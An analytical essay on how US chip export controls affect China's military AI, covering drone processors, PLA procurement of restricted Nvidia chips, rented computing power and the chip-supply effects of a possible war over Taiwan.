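A drone that loses its radio link has to run its AI on board, on a small, light chip that uses little power. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that such chips run models much smaller than the leading language models and overlap heavily with the chips in civilian robots. The paper uses the Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots, as its benchmark. It judged a Chinese equivalent likely in the near future because SMIC already had a 7 nm-class process. SMIC has since introduced a denser process.

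The National Academies nonetheless consider lower energy use critical for putting more intelligence into munitions and drones, and chips made with the newest processes use the least energy. The benefit varies by machine. For example, if a small drone's motors draw 200 watts and its processor draws 20, an older chip that needs twice the power for the same work raises the total from 220 watts to 240 and cuts flight time by about 8%. The loss of flight time grows if the drone has to run larger models.

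China can also make these chips in quantity. At a 70% yield, a wafer holds about 320 working chips of 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone processor. A million drones with one chip each would need about 3,100 wafers, or roughly five days of production if China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month. That would leave fewer wafers for Huawei's phones and AI chips, but Beijing can decide which orders are filled first.

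Command posts need more computing power. In August 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command clusters of unmanned vehicles. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the raw speed of Huawei's best and twice the memory bandwidth, so a job that fills one Nvidia server would take between two and seven Huawei servers. Seven servers would fit in a headquarters but may not fit in a vehicle near the front.

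### Data centres

When the US government introduced its chip controls in 2022, it said, in a passage quoted by SemiAnalysis, that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced weapons. Slower chips usually delay this kind of design work without making it impossible. The United States designed most of its present nuclear warheads before 1990, on computers slower than a modern phone. But it could also test them, whereas China has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996 and so relies more on simulation.

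The PLA's known requests are mostly small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 5,000 times as much computing power as those 16 chips. Another PLA unit wanted servers to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. The guesses can easily be divided among many chips, so a force with weaker chips can use more of them.

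A lag in chips could matter for military tasks that need either the best AI models or very many copies of them. Cyber operations may need both. A country whose AI finds software flaws a few months early can exploit them before the other side knows to repair them, and with seven times the computing power it can search far more software at once. But the lead in models has so far been a matter of months, and no major war has tested either advantage.

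### What the PLA buys

Most public evidence on the PLA's chips comes from its own procurement notices. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) reviewed 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies designed nearly all of the chips, and probably none needed an export licence at the time. The PLA bought them through seven intermediaries, none of which was on an American blacklist.

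The 2022 export controls made it illegal to export the strongest of these chips to China, but the PLA kept trying to buy them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific chip. The A100, which Washington banned in October 2022, appears in 177 of them, and the H100 appears in 58. In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology paid about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. If each held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster had about 3,800 chips, compared with the roughly 25,000 that trained GPT-4.

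A tender shows only that a unit wanted a chip, although WireScreen's title suggests more. The Wire China describes the same records as requests, and WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages. The notices could also understate the PLA's purchases, since its most secret units are the least likely to publish tenders.

Better evidence of actual purchases appeared in November 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two H200 chips in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report. It also rented time on servers containing H200s, A100s and A800s. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese records from 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought or rented access to restricted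 Nvidia chips through Chinese suppliers. Several buyers had close links to the defence industry or military research.

Renting computing power is harder to stop than buying chips. WireScreen describes a PLA logistics force that paid a Chinese computing company about $2.8 million for computing time. The chips stay in a civilian data centre inside China and the military sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to seize. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power concerns data centres abroad and would not cover such a deal.

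The PLA is also turning to Chinese suppliers. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of its tenders require domestic technology. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek's models (reported by CTech) and evidence that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips (reported by BusinessWorld). But a domestic label doesn't always mean domestic chips, as WireScreen found that units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands.

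### Whether the controls have a military effect

A commission that advises Congress on China found in its November 2026 annual report that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's trailed them, according to *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The commission said China had a considerable shortage of computing power, mainly because of export controls, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

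McFaul and Bresnick, two researchers at CSET, explain how this shortage could affect China's military. Chinese companies, not the government, develop the country's best AI models, often on American chips, and the PLA then adopts them. Controls that slow DeepSeek or Alibaba would therefore slow the PLA too, even if it never bought an American chip. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from procurement notices how many American chips the PLA uses.

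Others think the effect is mainly economic. Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them to build its forces. Kumar expects China to pay whatever military AI costs, because it can lower the cost later by producing at scale. Paul Triolo said in the South China Morning Post's *Second-tier ‘legacy chips’ at forefront of battle for semiconductor supremacy* that most basic military systems use older chips. He also lists drawbacks in an essay summarised by Asia Society, namely losses for American and allied firms and Chinese retaliation in critical minerals and rare earths, which American weapons also need.

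Cost is unlikely to stop the PLA. The $55 million cluster cost less than 0.03 per cent of China's official yearly defence budget of well over $200 billion. The PLA can also outbid or overrule civilian users when chips are scarce. McFaul and Bresnick's indirect route is more plausible, but it works only as far as the controls hold back Chinese AI companies, whose models have so far stayed within months of the American ones. If military AI comes to need as much computing power as a large AI company uses, the number of chips China can make will matter more, and money less.

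### Taiwan

An expert quoted by Federal News Network says the Pentagon struggles to replace old electronics because an aircraft carrier serves for decades and outlasts its original chips. A five-year lag looks short compared with that service life. A Chinese warship that enters service in 2030 could still be sailing in 2060, and the PLA could upgrade its computers several times in that period.

A war, however, is fought with what each side has when it starts. US intelligence agencies believe that Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027, which is not the same as deciding to attack. If the chance of a war over Taiwan were 3% a year, a purely illustrative figure, the chance of one within ten years would be 26%, and China is unlikely to have closed the gap in chips by then.

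How much the lag matters depends on when a war is fought. Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst, said in Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024) that new controls could not stop technologies on track for 2027 and were probably aimed at weapons due in 2035. In a war in the next year or two, both sides would mostly use equipment designed around old chips. In the mid-2030s, they would use drones and AI systems that are being designed now, while China is short of computing power.

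The United States also has to get its better chips into weapons in time, and it is slow to do so. CNAS found that over the past 15 years the Pentagon has taken longer and longer to field major weapons, and has spent too much on distant programmes and too little on equipment for the near term. If, for example, the Pentagon took ten years to put a new chip into service and the PLA took three, the PLA's newest weapons would contain more modern chips than America's even if China's chipmaking were five years behind.

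A war over Taiwan would also disrupt the United States' own chip supply. TSMC and a smaller Taiwanese foundry, UMC, are among the main makers of chips for the F-35 fighter, according to Bean and Kuehn. In 2022 the United States had none of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nm, according to the National Academies. TSMC and Intel have since begun making such chips in Arizona, but more than 90% of TSMC's capacity is still in Taiwan.

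If the fabs in Taiwan stopped and a tenth of Nvidia's production survived elsewhere, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly output would fall from about 26 times to less than three, even if Huawei made no more chips than before. Huawei's production would probably drop too, because SMIC depends on foreign parts and repairs. The United States would keep the chips it already had, about seven times China's total, but it would add few new ones. At recent growth rates, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a halt would soon have a noticeable effect.

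Because the Pentagon accounts for a small share of chip demand, a few American fabs could cover its needs if the government gave weapons priority. But moving a design to a different fab usually means redesigning the chip, and a war might end before the new version was ready.

Chips may also affect whether a war starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* warns that a China less reliant on Taiwanese chips has less economic reason to seek a diplomatic solution. If so, export controls that cut China off from TSMC's best processes would weaken that reason for restraint. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and the damage a war would do to the rest of China's trade would still deter it much more than the loss of chips.
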